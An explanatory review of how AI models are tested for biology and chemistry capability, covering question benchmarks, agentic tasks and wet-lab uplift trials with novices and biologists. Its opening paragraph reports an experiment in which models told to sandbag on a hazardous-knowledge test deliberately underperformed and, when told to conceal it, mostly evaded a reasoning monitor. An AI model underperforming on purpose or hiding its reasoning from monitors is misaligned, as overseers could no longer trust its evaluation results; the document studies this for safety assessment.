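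A low score is reassuring only if the model was not underperforming on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI tested the effect of instructing a model to sandbag. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told GPT-6 Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch covert sandbagging reliably. The models were following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that any of them sandbagged on the biology tests. But it makes a low score weaker evidence of a model's ability than a high score, because a model can give wrong answers on purpose much more easily than it can give right answers it doesn't have.

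### Software work and predictions

Answering questions is a small part of what scientists do. SecureBio's ABC-Bench tests models on longer biology tasks that people do at a computer. A June 2026 comparison measured eight models with software tools against 175 hours of expert work. In that time, experts could answer at least 350 questions on the VCT, which allowed them up to half an hour per question. Longer tasks each take much more expert time, which helps explain why expert baselines for them are rare. GPT-5.5 did well on ABC-Bench in April but did not surpass models that were already available.

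ReproBAIT, also from SecureBio, avoids the cost of recruiting experts by using their published results. An AI agent reads a paper about a biological AI model and tries to rebuild the model, and the score is the share of the original's performance that the rebuilt version achieves. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 78% and 107% across the tasks, so it outperformed the original scientists' model on at least one. But the agent's job is easier than the scientists' was, because it starts from a description of a method that already works. Scores are also hard to compare between reports. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85% in its own system card but 69% in GPT-6 Astra's, where SecureBio compared the two models on the same six tasks.

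Models have no such advantage when they must predict the result of an experiment. On SciPredict, a 2026 test built from recent studies in physics, biology and chemistry, models predicted 14% to 26% of results correctly and human experts about 20%. But the experts were better at judging which of their predictions were likely to be right. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. The experts' forecasts would therefore be much more useful to a laboratory deciding which experiments to skip.

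OpenAI has since begun to test this skill too. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. These estimates can be used to check whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, which is where models did worst on SciPredict. With 21 results, however, only a large improvement would show up clearly.

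### How little of the evidence is chemistry

OpenAI rates biology and chemistry as one category, but all four of its recurring tests are about biology. It prioritizes biology because biological threats could be more severe, and uses the biology results as indicators for the whole category. A High rating "in biology and chemistry" is therefore almost no evidence about how a model compares with chemists.

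The GPT-5.5 card includes a biochemistry test, with questions on chemical structures and the products of reactions. GPT-5.5 scored 32.3%, GPT-5.5 Pro 39.3% and the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking 31.0%. OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate any jump of 30% between models. It published no expert score, so the test can show a sudden improvement but not whether a model does better or worse than chemists. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has a section on medicinal chemistry, listed under beneficial capabilities and separate from the tests for dangerous ones.

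The main comparison with chemists, apart from the UK institute's private question set, is ChemBench, which Mirza, Alampara and colleagues published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025. It has more than 2,700 questions, which cover textbook knowledge, calculation and chemical intuition. Nineteen chemists answered 236 of them and could use tools such as web search on some. The best models outscored the best chemist on average.

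ChemBench covers chemistry far more broadly than the VCT covers biology, and much of it resembles a university exam. Models do well on exams, so beating experts on ChemBench is weaker evidence of ability in laboratory work than beating them on troubleshooting questions would be. The models also failed some basic tasks, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, a weakness SciPredict later found too. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. It is harder to guess whether their confidence has become more reliable, which may matter more than the average score to a chemist deciding which answers to check.

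## Trials of whether AI helps people do the work

A model that outscores virologists on a written test is useful to a novice only if the novice can ask it good questions, notice its mistakes and carry out its advice. Uplift trials test all three together. AI has helped novices a great deal on computer tasks, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, it made no clear difference to how many people finished the work.

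### Tasks done on a computer

The data company Scale AI and SecureBio published the broadest study of computer tasks in February 2026, in which Zhang and colleagues gave novices problems from eight biology tests. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical training and could program, typically did one coding task each. Participants with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

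On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, compared with 22.2% for experts. On the HPCT, novices scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it, compared with 31.0% for experts. Experts scored higher than novices with AI on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 32.5% to 25.3%.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the overall benefit as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17% in the study's adjusted figures, so novices using AI still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18% (0.219/1.219), close to the study's figure.

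The experts worked without AI and had at most half an hour per question, while the novices had ample time. The results therefore show that AI can make up for a lack of training on a written test, but not that a novice with AI would beat an expert with AI. The VCT and HPCT scores also come from only ten novices.

Models alone often scored higher than the novices they assisted. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices who used them. On the VCT, a novice who copied o3's answers could have expected to score about 44%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

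The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Assisted novices scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found the questions online, so this is weak evidence that a novice and a model work better together. AI gave no advantage on a long virology task for which every participant received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed the need to search the literature, where AI might have helped most.

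AISI found a similar benefit when it asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI's Trends Report does not give the two groups' success rates, which are needed to judge how much AI helped in practice. The same odds ratio would raise a 2% success rate to about 9%, or a 50% rate to about 82%.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

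Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, tested novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. All 153 had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they were probably better prepared than the general public.

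Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to pick materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All participants had four hours of training in AI use beforehand. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

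The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues had registered completion of all three as the main outcome. The table combines their figures with the rounded ones in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
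| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

Cell culture showed the clearest difference, with a one-sided P value of 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. A one-sided test looks only for a benefit, and a two-sided test would roughly double the P value. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% versus 62.5%) and the P value was 0.025. The AI group also finished the task about six days sooner. This is reasonable evidence that AI helped with cell culture, though Hong and colleagues compared several tasks, and one of them could look significant by chance.

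Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval ranges from a modest harm to a large benefit, but the probability of some benefit was 85.5% under their model.

Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was also ahead at every step except completing DNA assembly. (Active Site's shorter account counts 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gives up at an early step also misses every later step in that task, so an early lead can persist to the end. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps still gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped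 people get further.

### What nine completions can rule out

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had done so, that group would have been ahead.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise success from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that AI had no effect.

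The trial rules out the large effect that many people expected. At the upper end of the interval for the main outcome, success is 2.62 times as likely with AI, or about 17% if 6.6% succeed without it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median forecast was that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it.

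The 17 virologists in that survey were the furthest off, with median forecasts of 40% and 30%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 16% and 8%. Even for novices without AI, the virologists' median forecast was more than four times the actual success rate. Specialists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, which is a reason for caution about their opinions on what novices could do with AI.

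### How much of the result was bad advice

Hong and colleagues' count of material requests suggests that the difficulty in the DNA task was manual skill. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials and 56 of those asked for the right ones. Those 56 apparently knew what to do, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task.

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, checked the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used an unsuitable method. That left 29 with a workable plan. Assuming only these 29 could have succeeded, the success rate at the hands-on step was 12 out of 29, or 41%.

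In the conversations, the models often gave wrong advice about this choice, which people can make entirely on a computer. Bad advice therefore explains part of the null result. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

As a rough upper estimate, if better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group.

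The real gain would probably be smaller. The 29 people who had a workable plan may have been more careful or more able than the others, who might have failed at the bench even with the right plan. A wrong choice in a notebook could also be the participant's own mistake rather than the AI's. The recount covers only the AI group, so it does not show whether people without AI chose wrongly more or less often. Better advice on one step of one task would not necessarily help many more people complete all three tasks, since few people in either group produced the virus.

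No wet-lab trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the 2025 result and asked them about repeat trials. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. A trial of the same size would be too small to reliably distinguish either rate from the 6.6% who succeeded with the internet alone.

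Time is a bigger obstacle to repeating the trial than cost. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an account by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions. But it took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it ran. Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the faster question sets still predict anything useful.

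### Anthropic's trials with biologists

Anthropic has run its trials by asking people to write plans. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an early trial in which groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

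The results are hard for outsiders to interpret because Anthropic did not publish the scoring scale. Ho and Berg note that Anthropic's threshold for serious concern was a fivefold improvement on an internet-only score of 25%. That would require a score of 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%.

In 2026 Anthropic reported two further trials in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. The participants were PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise, according to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary. Another summary, *Section 2*, reports that people using Mythos Preview in the protocol trial averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol.

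These counts compare one model with another, so they do not measure uplift over the internet alone. The older Opus model did better than the newer one, which suggests that differences between participants or chance account for some of the variation. In the scenario trial, expert graders found no plan that both drew heavily on the model and could credibly be carried out.

Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the VCT, more than twice the expert average, but trained biologists who used it made several critical errors in a long protocol. A protocol has many parts that must all be right, whereas each VCT question concerns a single problem.

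Anthropic judged that its later model Mythos 5 could, without safeguards, "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed the model below its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

### What expert-level scores imply for uplift

Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, argued that a model that fails a biology test probably adds little risk, but that a model that passes may or may not add much, because tests leave out most of the complications of real work. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, likewise treats a test score as far from an estimate of real-world risk. Test developers accept part of this criticism. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data because tests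 built from published figures may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

Turner's earlier *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) calls the Scale AI and Active Site studies the most rigorous attempts so far to assess this risk empirically. Novices with AI models beat experts on the VCT in the Scale AI study, but novices with similar models gained little in the laboratory in the Active Site study. The contrast supports the sceptics, although the studies differed in their participants and tasks as well as in whether the work was physical.

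One counterargument is that imperfect tests can still be informative. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks no longer show differences between models, but that harder ones do. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real risks. Ho and Berg themselves thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections in 2025, because the tests could not rule out a serious risk.

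Laboratory trials also differ somewhat from real conditions. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, which made success easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing. But a determined person could spend longer than the trial's eight weeks and learn to use the models better. METR points out that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though images might have helped the models diagnose problems.

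It is unclear whether heavier use would have helped. Hong and colleagues found that neither the amount of AI use nor the number of images uploaded predicted success in cell culture. But in AISI's unpublished wet-lab studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding settles the question, because people may ask more questions when they are stuck or when they are unusually persistent.

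Sceptics also argue that advice cannot replace tacit knowledge, the skills people learn through hands-on practice. Ratings from Active Site's participants give this some support. Those with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique rather than just describe it. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see the models as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

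Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice needs days to learn manual techniques with supervision or weeks without it, weeks to months to learn to recognise common failures, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They regard expert judgement as a real barrier and basic laboratory skill as a weak one.

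The cell culture result fits the view of Jia and colleagues. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group succeeded without one. The evidence that Jia and colleagues cite is less direct. American institutions awarded 131,500 biology degrees in 2022, and 7,500 students enter a synthetic biology competition each year, but many of those people had teachers. Low success rates on Active Site's other core tasks also show that basic skills are not enough for a whole project.

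If Jia and colleagues are right, AI may matter more than the manual-skill argument implies. Diagnosing unfamiliar failures is the ability that takes people longest to acquire, and models do well on the VCT, which tests something close to it. Novices could learn the manual part by practice and get some of the judgement from a model. In 2025, however, the models' advice was often wrong and novices could not tell.

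People with training are worth studying because they might benefit from a model before novices do. They can ask more precise questions and reject bad answers, and they start closer to success. A trial of novices could therefore find no uplift even if the same models were already helping trained people.

The case for novice trials is that novices far outnumber experts, so a model that made them competent would greatly increase the number of people able to attempt harmful work. Novice trials are also easier to run, because researchers can recruit students and score them on established procedures. Righetti notes that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success in novel research is harder to define. He wants pilot studies with experts to begin now, because the methods will take several attempts to get right.
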